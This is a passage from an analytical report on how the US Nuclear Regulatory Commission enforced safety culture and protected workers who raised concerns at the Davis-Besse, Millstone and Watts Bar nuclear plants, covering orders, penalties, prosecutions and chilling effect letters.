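The corrective action program improved more slowly. FENOC rewrote its procedure and hired analysts to work on condition reports. But in March 2004 notes on how it had closed the restart issues, the NRC recorded that an inspection team had still found FENOC's evaluations inadequate and "based upon preconceived conclusions". Staff had made the same mistake with the flanges before the hole closed the plant. The corrective actions that followed from the evaluations were also inadequate, and FENOC had failed to fix some earlier violations that the NRC had treated as non-cited, a treatment that depends on the licensee fixing them.

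FENOC promised further improvements. In a letter of 5 March 2004, the NRC (2004) said that these should work if the company carried them out properly, but that many were too recent to evaluate. The agency approved the restart three days later.

Waiting longer to restart might not have helped much, even if the decision looks hasty. The pressure to keep producing electricity had contributed to the bad decisions at Davis-Besse, and staff feel little of that pressure while a reactor is shut down. In 2003, inspectors could see whether an engineer wrote a good cause evaluation, but not whether managers would stop a running reactor because of it.

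### The new employee concerns program and the surveys

In early 2003 FENOC replaced its ombudsman program with an employee concerns program. NRC inspectors reviewed all its cases from that year and considered the new program a significant improvement. They also looked at staff surveys by the quality assurance department and the program itself. In both, about 95% of respondents said they understood their responsibility to raise issues they believed to be significant for safety, whether with a manager, in the corrective action program or through the employee concerns program. The inspectors' own interviews confirmed this.

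The figure is encouraging, but it only measures whether people knew their duty. They could know it and still not feel free to carry it out, and that freedom is the subject of the NRC's 1996 policy. A site-wide average can also hide fear within a single department.

An example soon arose at AVI, the plant's food service contractor. The NRC's *EA-04-224* (2005) describes how AVI's managers threatened to dismiss three employees for trying to raise a concern about a cashier's fitness for duty. NRC investigators began work on the case in February 2004 and concluded that the threats were retaliation. FENOC settled through mediation, and the NRC agreed not to issue a notice of violation. In return, FENOC had to train contractors' staff in the safety-conscious work environment, give AVI's managers the kind of training its own managers had received, and add surveys of contractors to its quarterly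 monitoring, which apparently hadn't covered workers like AVI's.

### The 2004 order and its yearly assessments

The NRC dealt with the remaining doubts through a confirmatory order, which makes a licensee's agreed commitments legally binding. FENOC's agreement made little difference, because the NRC (2004) announced on 26 February 2004 that it would issue the order with or without it, and that the plant could not restart until the conditions were in force.

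For five years, FENOC had to hire outsiders to assess its operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture annually. It also had to shut the plant down in the middle of the first operating cycle to inspect important parts of the coolant boundary. The NRC closed the oversight panel in May 2005, but the annual assessments continued. The agency reviewed all 20 assessments, checked the assessors' credentials, and concluded in September 2009 that FENOC had met the order's conditions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

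The order's duration was probably its most useful feature. A company that has just lost two years of production will focus on safety culture, and the assessments continued well after that focus might have faded. Their main weakness was that FENOC chose and paid the assessors, although the NRC could do its own inspections.

### The NRC's $5.45 million penalty

In April 2005 the NRC proposed the largest fine in its history. The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005) identifies nine violations and proposes penalties for five.

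| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor from May 2000 to February 2002 with a leak through its pressure boundary | $5,000,000 |
| Wilfully keeping records which said that staff had cleaned and inspected the whole vessel head | $110,000 |
| Wilfully closing at least three condition reports without finding the source of the leak or removing the acid | $110,000 |
| Wilfully failing to follow the boric acid procedure, and postponing a modification meant to correct earlier failures | $110,000 |
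| Wilfully giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information in two letters in 2001 | $120,000 |

The NRC had considered doubling the four smaller penalties because FENOC had not found the violations itself and had corrected them only under considerable pressure. But the law capped penalties at $110,000 per violation per day, or $120,000 from November 2000. The agency could have fined FENOC about $75 million for the leak by counting every day of operation. It chose $5 million because it regarded penalties as a deterrent rather than a punishment, and because the shutdown had already cost the company heavily.

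The penalty for closing the condition reports was therefore about 2% of the total, which is unlikely to have worried a large utility much. The prospect of a two-year shutdown was a stronger reason to investigate leaks properly, but only if managers believed it could happen to them.

### The settlement and the cases against individuals

In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects over its false statements to the NRC, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). In exchange, the Justice Department deferred prosecution. FENOC admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in autumn 2001 to keep the plant running. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company also had to help prosecute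 the people accused of misleading the agency.

A grand jury indicted three of them: Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor coolant system; David Geisen, his supervisor; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's letters. Four other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. Juries acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko on three counts each. Both men received three years' probation, and the court fined Geisen $7,500 and Siemaszko $4,500.

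The NRC separately barred four people from nuclear work for five years. Two of them, Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt, settled. Geisen appealed to the agency's licensing board, which held its own hearing and set aside his ban because the evidence did not show that he had known his information was false. The Commission upheld that decision. The board cleared him even though it needed only to find guilt more likely than not, while the jury that convicted him had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The conflicting outcomes suggest that when several people edit a letter, it is hard to tell whether one of them lied or trusted a colleague's figures.

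### Andrew Siemaszko

Siemaszko joined Davis-Besse in 1999 and was in charge of cleaning the vessel head during the 2000 outage. According to Gibbons's opinion in *United States v. Siemaszko* (2010), which decided his appeal, he wrote in a condition report that the head should be free of boron deposits so that staff could inspect the nozzles. He also placed a restraint on the restart until someone had dealt with the problem. Geisen lifted the restraint, saying that workers would clean the head completely before the plant started up, but they didn't. This supports the account of Siemaszko's defenders, who included the Union of Concerned Scientists. Mother Jones' *How We Almost Blew Up Ohio* (2008) reports that they point to documents showing he repeatedly told his bosses the head needed a thorough cleaning.

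The NRC cited records from that outage as grounds for its ban. Its order to Siemaszko (NRC, 2005) cites the work order entry "work performed without deviation" and a statement in the condition report that the cleaning had removed the accumulated boron. According to the NRC, he knew that acid remained, and the company lifted the restraint partly because of what he had written.

His defenders reply that the four words in the work order referred to a different job, replacing plastic covers on the head. The dates partly support them. The NRC's order dates the entry to 25 April 2000 and the lifting of the restraint to 27 April, but the agency's task force found that workers washed the head on 28 April. He may instead have signed the work off early, or one of the dates may be wrong. In any case, their explanation doesn't account for the statement in the condition report.

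The criminal case concerned what FENOC told the NRC in 2001, when the company wanted to postpone the nozzle inspection. Siemaszko's first draft stated that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. Prasoon Goyal, a colleague who had inspected the head in 1996, questioned this, and "95%" became "majority", then "90%", before Cook removed the figure. A later letter claimed that staff had viewed 45 of the 69 nozzles in 2000, but an expert who studied the videotape for the government could see 23.

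Siemaszko also prepared a table of results for each nozzle. According to a footnote, staff had inspected the entire head in 1996, although Goyal had reminded him that this was untrue. FENOC's analysts calculated how far a crack could have grown starting from the 1996 inspection, so the false footnote made the delay look safer. At the trial, a federal investigator testified that Siemaszko had admitted giving the NRC inaccurate or misleading information. The investigator also testified that Siemaszko had called himself a hero to the company and said he had received a $1,000 bonus.

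Siemaszko said in his defence that others had rewritten his drafts, that he had never seen the final version of the letter containing the table, and that Geisen and Miller had dictated its footnotes. Gibbons wrote that a rational jury could have agreed with him about the 1996 footnote. But an appeal court decides only whether the evidence was sufficient to convict, and she and her colleagues held that it was.

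FENOC had fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002. Siemaszko filed a whistleblower complaint, but investigators dismissed it, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008). He accepted the NRC's five-year ban in June 2009 and lost his criminal appeal a year later.

Both sides could be largely right. Siemaszko reported the acid in 2000 and tried to keep the plant shut down until workers had removed it. When they left some behind, he went along with the claim that they had removed it all, and by 2001 he was helping the company defend that claim to the NRC.

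### What the prosecution may do to reporting

Prosecutors charged Siemaszko with deceiving the NRC, not with writing a condition report. The NRC relies so heavily on licensees' records that it has to be able to punish people who lie to it, including engineers who earlier reported the problem they lied about.

Other engineers may instead have concluded that putting a problem in writing was risky. The man who wrote the report and asked for the restraint lost his career, and his name was in the file because he had written things down. Someone who saw the acid and said nothing would have been much harder to prosecute. The most senior person indicted was a manager of plant engineering, so the people who controlled the schedule could appear to have escaped prosecution. It is hard to know how this affected reporting at other plants, where some engineers may have become more careful about the truth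 and others may have written less.

Goyal's case is almost as discouraging. He challenged the figures by email, signed the first letter after Siemaszko and Cook assured him that there was no problem, and lost his job too. His case suggests that recording doubts does not protect someone who then signs.

A licensee can reduce the damage by separating the roles of reporting a problem and certifying that it is fixed. Davis-Besse often assigned a problem to the person who had reported it, who then had to certify the fix, sometimes under pressure from an outage schedule. If someone else verifies the repair, the reporter never has to make the statement that could lead to a court case. Managers can then promise that nobody will suffer for reporting a problem, including a mistake of their own, without excusing false records.

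### The consultants' report and the 2007 dispute

An insurance claim brought FENOC's account of the causes into question again. FENOC's policy with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covered sudden, unforeseeable events but not ordinary wear and tear. The insurer disputed the claim, so FENOC hired Exponent, a consulting firm, to provide expert testimony for the arbitration.

Exponent finished its report in December 2006. Its conclusions are in Powers (2007), *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*, the extracts that FENOC's director of fleet engineering sent to the NRC in March. Argonne National Laboratory had tested metal from nozzle 3 for the NRC and found that it cracked three to four times faster than the industry's standard curve, which FENOC's root cause report had apparently used. Exponent therefore shortened the timeline:

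- The crack reached the top of the weld around spring 1999 and began to leak very slowly around the outage of spring 2000.
- By May 2001 it was large enough to cause substantial corrosion.
- Around October or November 2001, the total leak reached 0.16 gallons a minute, and the steel then disappeared rapidly.

Exponent called this an "event of the moment" that nobody could have foreseen. FENOC's original investigators thought that the acid had been corroding the head for several years and that staff would have detected the leak before the 2000 outage if they had followed the boric acid procedure.

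The NRC had reason to object, because FENOC had based its corrective actions on the earlier explanation and the agency had relied on those actions when it approved the restart. If the damage had been unforeseeable, the company would have had much less need to change how it treated safety. The NRC asked for an explanation in April 2007, found the reply unsatisfactory, and issued a formal demand for information on 14 May.

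In *Response to Demand for Information*, FENOC's president, Hagan (2007), wrote that the company stood by its root cause reports and accepted full responsibility. He conceded that the earlier reply might have given the impression that FENOC endorsed everything in Exponent's report. He maintained that no rule had required FENOC to disclose the report, but said the company should have told the NRC about it by December. FENOC promised to start screening technical reports from commercial disputes for their bearing on safety.

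Exponent's crack measurements deserve to be taken seriously, and the NRC had accepted the original technical explanation only as "plausible" because too little physical evidence remained to settle the question. But the phrase "event of the moment" comes from the insurance policy. The new timeline also fits poorly with the fine iron oxide that staff found on the radiation monitors' filters in 1999, a year before the crack supposedly began to leak.

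Even if Exponent was right about the speed of the corrosion, the damage might still have been preventable. By Exponent's own account, the nozzle leaked for well over a year before the worst corrosion, under a pile of old acid that made the leak almost impossible to see. Staff could have removed that pile in 2000. Faster corrosion would also have made the extra weeks of operation that FENOC obtained at the end of 2001 more dangerous.

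### Changes at the NRC and the argument over safety culture

The NRC's task force had made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations concerned cracking, the use of experience from other plants, inspection and project management, and the integrity of safety barriers. The agency ordered operators of vulnerable plants to examine their vessel heads with methods that could find cracks before they leaked. It also began to audit every three years whether licensees were keeping their promises to it, and set a minimum staffing level for its inspectors at each site.

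The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC should have found the corrosion and that its decision to let the plant run until February 2002 lacked credibility. The NRC had used guidance meant for licence amendments and documented its reasoning poorly. Its risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. GAO also found that the NRC was poor at detecting early signs of decline, deciding when to shut a plant, and checking what happened after an incident, and that it had no plans to address these general weaknesses.

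The NRC disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations, one on finding safety problems earlier and the other on guidance for shutdown decisions. The first recommendation was partly about safety culture, because a licensee's attitude to safety can deteriorate well before its equipment does. NEI had objected in 1997 that inspectors could only judge such matters subjectively, and that was still a problem.

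The NRC nevertheless moved towards GAO's position. It decided that a weak safety culture was one of the root causes at Davis-Besse, and changed its inspections and performance assessments to detect the same weakness at other plants. From 2006, inspectors considered whether cultural problems had contributed to their findings, and the NRC could ask a plant with serious findings to have its safety culture assessed. This is a sensible use of evidence that inspectors already collect, but it gives less warning than GAO wanted because something has to go wrong before there is a finding to examine.

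### Whether the change lasted

FENOC had to shut the reactor down again barely 24 hours after restarting it because two types of valve had failed. Hauter (2004), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, accepted that shutting down was right but asked why nobody had found the faults in the previous two years. In May 2005 the NRC issued a White finding against the plant, two weeks before it closed the oversight panel. By 2009, according to the NRC, FENOC had addressed the organisational problems behind the corrosion.

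A better test came in February 2010, when staff examined every nozzle in the replacement head and found signs of cracking in 24 of them. The head had been in service for only six years, and the metal had cracked unusually fast. They found a little boric acid on the steel but no serious corrosion. The NRC allowed the plant to restart after repairs and required another new head in 2011.

Nobody examined the centre of the head in 2000, but this time staff checked all of it before the acid could do much harm. That is an improvement, but NRC rules now required the inspection, so it is better evidence that the rules worked than that the plant's culture had changed.

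## Millstone and Watts Bar: enforcement where workers feared to speak

Engineers at Davis-Besse wrote down what they saw, and the company failed to act on it. At Millstone in Connecticut and Watts Bar in Tennessee, workers had reason to think they could lose their jobs for speaking up, and the NRC intervened over the work environment itself.

The NRC expects a safety-conscious work environment but doesn't require one, so it can use some of its tools without proving a violation. It generally tries those before stronger ones.

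### From interviews to penalties

Inspectors start by talking to people. According to the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2015), their questions cover four topics: whether workers are willing to raise concerns and managers encourage them to do so, whether workers trust the corrective action program, whether they trust the employee concerns program, and whether they think managers prevent retaliation.

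If the answers are bad enough, the NRC can write one of two kinds of public letter, which used to share a name. One kind follows an official finding of retaliation. Utility Dive describes a case at PSEG, which ran a nuclear site in New Jersey. A PSEG contractor had fired Robert Scull, a security manager, after he raised concerns about staffing, and a jury awarded him $400,000. The NRC held PSEG responsible and gave it 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from discouraging others from raising concerns.

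The NRC can send the other kind of letter without a finding of retaliation. Since the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2014), only this kind has been called a chilling effect letter. In it the NRC makes requests, whereas in the standard letter after a retaliation finding, the NRC tells the licensee that it is "required" to answer and that the agency will use the answer to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke its licence.

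When the NRC finds an apparent violation, the licensee can ask for mediation with the agency, as FENOC did over its food service contractor. If the two sides reach an agreement, the NRC usually writes the licensee's promises into a confirmatory order and drops or reduces the penalty. Breaking the order is itself a violation.

Without a settlement, the NRC can issue a notice of violation and a civil penalty, and it can cite individual managers or ban them from nuclear work. These measures require the most proof, and the accused can demand a hearing, which the NRC may lose, as it did over David Geisen's ban after Davis-Besse. Refusing to let a closed reactor restart costs a licensee the most, but the NRC can do this only when the reactor is already shut or the agency has grounds to shut it.

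### What leads to a chilling effect letter

NRC staff begin with the number of allegations from a site. The NRC manual's rough threshold is 2.25 times the median for a site with one reactor, 3 times for two reactors and 4.5 times for three. Staff then consider whether the number is rising, whether the allegations come from one department or mention fear, and how many are anonymous. The manual warns against dismissing a run of complaints from one person, who may be writing on behalf of colleagues too nervous to complain themselves.

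A single event, such as a manager humiliating someone in front of a crew, can also be enough. Staff ask how many people saw it, how senior the manager was, how bad the behaviour was and which routes workers still trust. If people avoid their supervisor but still write condition reports, the licensee can at least learn about equipment problems.

In deciding whether to send a letter, the NRC should give the most weight to what the licensee has already done about the problem. If the licensee's response is prompt and likely to work, the NRC may decide against a letter. This rewards managers for acting early, but also for producing an impressive plan.

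An allegation review board discusses the evidence, and its chair decides whether to draft a letter after consulting the head of the regional office. The agency's enforcement office also has to concur. The letter sets out the NRC's concern without identifying whoever complained, and typically asks for a reply within 30 days. It asks the licensee to:

- have people from outside the affected department assess the work environment;
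- explain why it interviewed or surveyed the number and mix of people that it did;
- describe its corrective actions and how it will measure whether they worked;
- tell the workforce about the letter.

The NRC then checks the licensee's survey questions and samples and may run its own interviews or focus groups. It closes the letter when the licensee has made "reasonable progress", a much lower standard than fixing the problem.

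A chilling effect letter rests on the 1996 policy statement and the 2005 guidance, so it isn't a finding of violation. A licensee that answers it poorly gets more questions and inspections. The letter counts in the NRC's regular assessment of a reactor's performance, and anybody can read it, including investors and local politicians.

### Millstone and its outside overseer

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, noticed that crews refuelling Unit 1 were moving the entire core into the spent fuel pool, and sooner after shutdown than the plant's safety analysis assumed. The analysis treated a full transfer as an unusual event, so the pool's cooling system might not have removed enough heat if something else had failed. Galatis argued with the company for well over a year before he went to the NRC, whose staff already knew about the practice.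 In August 1995 he and a campaign group filed a formal petition, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put him on its cover.

In 1993 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for retaliating against Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported a defect in pressure instruments. His case showed other workers what could happen if they complained. The problem continued after the fine, and a 1996 NRC review concluded that Millstone had for years been intolerant of dissent and had discouraged people from asking questions.

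By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut, and the NRC had so many doubts about whether the plant matched its licence that Northeast Utilities needed the Commission's permission to restart any of them. On 24 October the agency ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan. The oversight would continue until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

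The company chose and paid Little Harbor Consultants, but the NRC had to approve the choice. The consultants interviewed staff, read the employee concerns program's files and watched how managers behaved, and they gave their findings to the NRC as well as the company, often in public meetings. The company had to meet four tests:

- workers were willing to raise concerns;
- line managers dealt with those concerns effectively;
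- the employee concerns program worked;
- managers could recognise retaliation, or the fear of it, and respond properly.

The last test proved useful in August 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about the plant's work on motor-operated valves. The company concluded that the dismissals were wrong and offered to correct them. It also set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary decisions before they took effect. Other licensees, including the owner of Watts Bar, have since used similar boards. Workers could see from this case how the new managers responded to a mistake, and they probably learned more from that than from any policy document.

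Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998, but Unit 1 never ran again. The Commission lifted the order in March 1999, shortly before it let Unit 2 restart. By then, the consultants and NRC inspectors had found that workers were generally willing to raise concerns and that the company usually handled them properly.

That evidence is better than most because outsiders gathered it over about two years and could compare what managers promised with what they did. But for most of that time the company was losing money on closed reactors and needed good reports to reopen them, so managers had a strong incentive to treat workers well. It is impossible to say how long the change would have lasted under the same owner, because Northeast Utilities sold the plant in 2001.

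### Watts Bar before the letter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the federal government, ran three nuclear stations in 2016: Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee and Browns Ferry in Alabama. Because it is a federal body, it has its own inspector general, who doesn't answer to the managers he investigates.

In 2009 TVA accepted a confirmatory order covering all three stations. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017), which includes a review by the consulting firm NTD, reports that NRC investigators had looked into two cases at Browns Ferry. In one, they found that TVA had demoted a mechanic for raising a concern about its drug-testing and fitness-for-duty program. TVA's actions under the order were meant to keep its workplaces free of retaliation.

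Watts Bar's ratings then fell in successive surveys. In 2013, Synergy, a firm that surveyed many nuclear plants, ranked it in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety-conscious work environment. Workers wrote an unusually large number of comments on their survey forms (1,203), and 82% were negative. Fourteen were about retaliation and eleven about the fear of it. These are small shares, but workers who fear retaliation may not mention either on a company survey.

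TVA drew up an improvement plan and in 2015 hired another firm, the Gelfond Group, to conduct the survey. NTD could find no record of the firm having assessed nuclear safety culture before. TVA cited the new results as a sign of progress, but they showed Watts Bar doing worse than TVA's other two stations.

The corrective action program gave TVA another chance to notice weaknesses in its safety culture. In 2013 TVA investigated why its plans for floods at Watts Bar and Sequoyah were inadequate, and the investigators found such weaknesses. TVA decided that an action plan from 2012 already covered them. When investigators found cultural weaknesses behind a fire protection problem at Watts Bar in 2015, TVA relied on the 2013 investigation, and therefore on the same 2012 plan. A contractor working on the fire protection case had recommended addressing how people behaved, but managers rejected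 the idea. One member of that team told the inspector general's investigators that leaders feared a report blaming safety culture could jeopardise the licence for Unit 2, which TVA was then trying to bring into service.

The pressure increased in the autumn of 2015, when Unit 1 was due for refuelling. At a meeting of around 100 people, a senior manager asked if anyone doubted they could finish the outage in 30 days, and told anyone who did to leave. One man there took this to mean leaving the company. An executive told the same meeting that operators would no longer have a "pocket veto" over the schedule.

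When one operator questioned an action, a manager replied that it came from "the people who fire people with licenses". That remark was alarming because the NRC examines licensed operators individually and holds them responsible for running the reactor safely, so they have to be able to refuse an instruction they think is dangerous.

Someone at Watts Bar complained to the NRC in December 2015. On 4 January 2016, the inspector general's hotline received a complaint about a chilled and hostile environment in the operations department, and TVA's employee concerns program received similar concerns that month. The inspector general opened an investigation and shared what he learned with the NRC.

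### The letter of 23 March 2016

In *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), the NRC told TVA that operators at Watts Bar did not feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers. They feared retaliation and thought nobody would deal with the concerns. The agency based this finding on allegations, inspections and several months of interviews.

The NRC was also worried because people outside the control room had been exerting "undue influence" on the licensed operators, which had affected how they operated the plant. It had found no serious safety violations, but it objected to the weakening of the operators' independence, a safeguard that would matter most when an operator needed to say no.

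In the letter, the NRC asked TVA to explain six things: what it would do immediately, how independent people would assess the workplace, whether it had carried out the 2009 order effectively, whether other departments had the same problem, how it would measure its corrective actions, and how it would address the past performance of its corrective action and employee concerns programs. The NRC noted that managers had not fully acknowledged or acted on the information both programs had given them about the decline.

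The request about other departments is for an extent-of-condition review of workers' fear of speaking up. This is much harder than checking work orders for blank signature lines, because workers who are afraid may not want to say so.

When the NRC (2016) announced the letter, Catherine Haney, the head of its southeastern region, said the agency believed TVA's management "understands these issues", but that belief proved too optimistic.

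### How TVA diagnosed itself

Before the letter arrived, TVA had already appointed a new site vice president, moved the previous one into a planning role, and brought in a temporary executive to watch how the plant's leaders behaved. TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), dated 22 April, also reports that TVA told staff in the outage control centre, which coordinates work while a reactor is shut down, that the main control room had final authority over the plant. This directly addressed the NRC's concern about outside influence.

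The response accepted that there was a problem in the operations department but repeatedly called it a "degraded work environment", a phrase with no meaning in NRC guidance. The team behind the response came mostly from TVA. A senior executive from Browns Ferry led it, and a retired NRC regional administrator served as the outside expert. The team was independent of Watts Bar but hardly of TVA, whose nuclear executives it briefed during its work.

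NTD's review for the TVA Office of the Inspector General harshly criticized the result. TVA had listed 51 actions and finished 25 of them before it sent its response, but the root cause analysis was not complete until 3 May. TVA had therefore chosen nearly all its remedies before establishing the cause. The analysis covered only the period from June 2015, which excluded the 2013 survey and most of the history since the 2009 order. It concluded that managers had communicated badly and that operators had wrongly perceived retaliation. NTD thought several managers had in fact threatened and intimidated people.

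A member of Watts Bar's leadership team said that leaders "heavily managed" the results of root cause evaluations. In February 2016, TVA's employee concerns program had hired two outside investigators. *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum 2017) quotes the review's finding that program staff removed the words "chilled work environment" from the investigators' report and wrote its executive summary themselves. According to Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, TVA's lawyers had told staff to write "degraded" instead.

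The lawyers probably thought the words "chilled work environment" were risky to put on paper because the NRC writes public letters about such environments. A drawback of these chilling effect letters is that they give a licensee's lawyers a reason to keep the accurate description out of reports that managers need to read.

TVA disputed parts of this, saying that NTD's information was out of date, that its method was doubtful, and that the inspector general was straying into the NRC's work. It generally agreed with NTD's recommendations, however, and said it had already acknowledged a chilled environment at Watts Bar and management's part in creating it. Lochbaum reports another criticism from the review, that none of the 51 actions dealt with upper management. That seems a little harsh given the change of site vice president, although it may be fair for TVA's corporate executives.

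Other outsiders broadly agreed with NTD. In August 2016 TVA hired Conger & Elsea, another consulting firm, which found warning signs of a chilled environment outside the operations department. It recommended reopening the root cause analysis, according to TVA's *Update to the Tennessee Valley Authority's Response to NRC Letter* (2017). NRC inspectors reported in October that operations had improved but several other groups had substantial weaknesses. They told TVA that it was "not meeting the Commission's expectation" for safety culture.

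### What the surveys and interviews can show

Lochbaum gives figures from surveys of individual departments at Watts Bar in 2016.

| Department | Feel free to report problems | Can report without fear of retaliation | Have seen behaviour contrary to a healthy safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 36% | 55% | 91% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Security | Not given | 34% | 67% |
| Engineering | Not given | 67% | 66% |
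| Radiation protection | Not given | Not given | 78% |

These figures look terrible, but they may describe very few people, as Lochbaum doesn't say how many were surveyed. The maintenance figures are exactly what 4, 6 and 10 people out of 11 would produce, and two chemists with opposite views would produce the whole chemistry row. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, so this is only a suspicion. The most striking number in his article, that 75% of the employee concerns program's own staff felt unable to raise concerns without fear, could likewise mean three people out of four. The small number would matter less there, because everyone else was supposed to confide in those people.

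NTD drew on more than 400 interviews by the inspector general's investigators, who chose whom to see and what to ask based on the matter they were investigating. NTD said that this was not a normal safety culture assessment. The interviews are good evidence that managers made certain threats, especially where two people remembered the same remark, but they are a poor guide to how many workers were afraid. Conger & Elsea's interviews and focus groups included more than a tenth of Watts Bar's employees, from every level and type of work, so they probably better show how widespread the problem was.

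Fear also distorts survey and interview results. During TVA's root cause analysis, some instrument technicians picked at random for interviews refused to take part. One told the interviewers, "We're not going to talk to you." Another turned his badge around so that nobody could record his name among those who declined. A survey that leaves such people out will make the department look healthier than it is.

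Managers can also interfere with surveys. One manager said a senior leader had ordered him to discipline a subordinate for letting his team answer a safety culture survey the way they did. After such an order, a better score the next year could mean only that workers had learned what to write.

One advantage of allegation counts is that managers don't collect them. Watts Bar workers and contractors made 34 allegations to the NRC in 2016, the most of any plant in the country. Sequoyah, another TVA plant, was second with 18, and the next plant had 12. The monthly rate at Watts Bar rose from about two in the first eight months (18 allegations) to four in the last four months (16 allegations), after TVA had carried out many of its corrective actions.

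The TVA Office of the Inspector General took the rise in allegations as a bad sign, and it probably was one. But the letter may also have encouraged people to complain by showing them that the NRC was listening. The NRC suggests comparing allegations with the number of concerns raised inside the plant, which would help separate these explanations. A rise in both would suggest that people were becoming bolder, while a rise in allegations alone would suggest that they had given up on raising concerns with TVA.

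TVA's new measures, which it described to the NRC in April 2017, had some of the same flaws. The employee concerns program, which workers distrusted, would run monthly surveys. TVA would also check that the number of condition reports at Watts Bar was within 500 of the number at its other plants. But one of those plants, Sequoyah, had the second highest number of allegations in the country, so matching it was a weak target. Two other measures look more useful. TVA would audit its disciplinary decisions every quarter, and an outside firm would survey the whole site by September.

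### The second order and the 2020 penalties

The NRC had asked whether TVA had carried out the 2009 order. In March 2017 inspectors reported that from November 2014 to August 2016, TVA had not followed some of the review processes the order required. These processes were supposed to catch retaliation in disciplinary decisions before it happened. The lapse spanned the autumn of the 30-day outage.

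TVA's April 2016 response had also misled the NRC. It indicated that TVA had finished evaluating how well it had carried out the order, when it had not, and the NRC relied on this to conclude that TVA was complying. The NRC treated the inaccurate statement as a low-level, non-cited violation, which seems lenient for a false answer to a question in a chilling effect letter.

TVA asked for mediation over the breach, and in July 2017 the NRC issued a second confirmatory order, partly because TVA had not complied with the first. In it, TVA accepted further binding commitments on its work environment and its handling of disciplinary cases.

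Three years later, in August 2020, the NRC proposed a penalty of $606,942 against TVA for four violations of the ban on retaliation. It also took action against two former senior managers in TVA's licensing department, which deals with the NRC. A law firm's *Nuclear Employer Alert* called it the agency's most significant retaliation case in recent years. Two of the violations concerned a Sequoyah employee who had questioned how TVA handled two technical violations and had warned of a possible chilling effect in the corporate licensing department.

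The NRC dated the retaliation to 2018 and afterwards, when TVA was under an order about chilled work environments. If the NRC was right, managers at TVA's headquarters punished someone for warning about the problem the order addressed. TVA contested the case. The findings came from the NRC's staff, so they deserve less weight than a judgment after a full hearing.

In November 2020 the agency proposed a further penalty of $903,471 over Watts Bar itself. It was for starting up Unit 1 in November 2015 despite operators' doubts, and for inaccurate information that TVA later gave the NRC. The proposal came five years after the events that had made operators afraid, and by then many workers would have drawn their own conclusions about whether anyone would be punished.

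### Whether enforcement worked

Critics can point to how often the NRC acted against TVA. It issued an order in 2009, a chilling effect letter in 2016, another order in 2017 and penalties in 2020, all concerned with people's freedom to speak. NTD couldn't identify any earlier corrective action that had produced a lasting improvement in TVA's safety culture. It thought this was because TVA kept changing procedures, job titles and policy statements, but not how its managers behaved.

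Lochbaum, who had monitored safety culture at Millstone and Davis-Besse, thought the problems at Watts Bar were comparable. The difference, he argued, was that the NRC had kept the other two plants closed until they improved, while Watts Bar kept running. He wanted the NRC to consider requiring TVA to explain formally why it should be allowed to keep operating the plant.

The case for the NRC is that it had found no serious safety violations at Watts Bar at the time, and shutting down a working reactor because of interviews would have been hard to defend in court. The reactors at Millstone and Davis-Besse, by contrast, were already shut for physical or licensing reasons. The letter also produced results within months. Operators told investigators that the new site vice president was more approachable, and inspectors saw improvement in the department the letter was about. Through follow-up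 inspections, the NRC discovered the wider problem, the breach of the 2009 order and the misleading reply.

Browns Ferry offers some further support for the view that close inspection helps. Its treatment of workers was the reason for the 2009 order. After a serious valve failure, it also received the NRC's most intensive type of inspection. In 2012 it still had trouble with workers' trust in managers, but by the 2013 survey it ranked in the second quarter of the industry for safety culture. Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which were under the same order, ranked near the bottom. The order alone can't explain the difference. Close inspection might, although Browns Ferry may simply have had better managers by then.

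The critics seem right about the 2009 order and less clearly right about the letter. An order is not much better than a policy statement if nobody checks compliance, and the NRC took almost two years to notice that TVA had stopped following this one. At Millstone an outside firm monitored the plant continuously, and at Davis-Besse outsiders returned every year. The NRC could have required similar outside checks at TVA, and NTD's recommendation of repeated independent assessments is much the same idea.

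The comparison is limited because it rests on three companies, two of which had closed reactors they badly wanted to reopen. One can't tell how much of the improvement came from the outsiders and how much from the cost of staying shut. The NRC also intervenes only at plants in trouble, and some of those would have improved anyway under new managers. A licensee that quietly fixed its workplace after an inspector's awkward questions would never appear in this record, which makes enforcement look less effective than it is.

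### Pressure to do less

The industry has long thought the NRC does too much about retaliation complaints. After a 1999 review of how the agency had handled such complaints at Millstone, the NRC changed its approach and brought a series of cases that employers considered unfair. Accused managers have a legitimate grievance when an investigation drags on for years.

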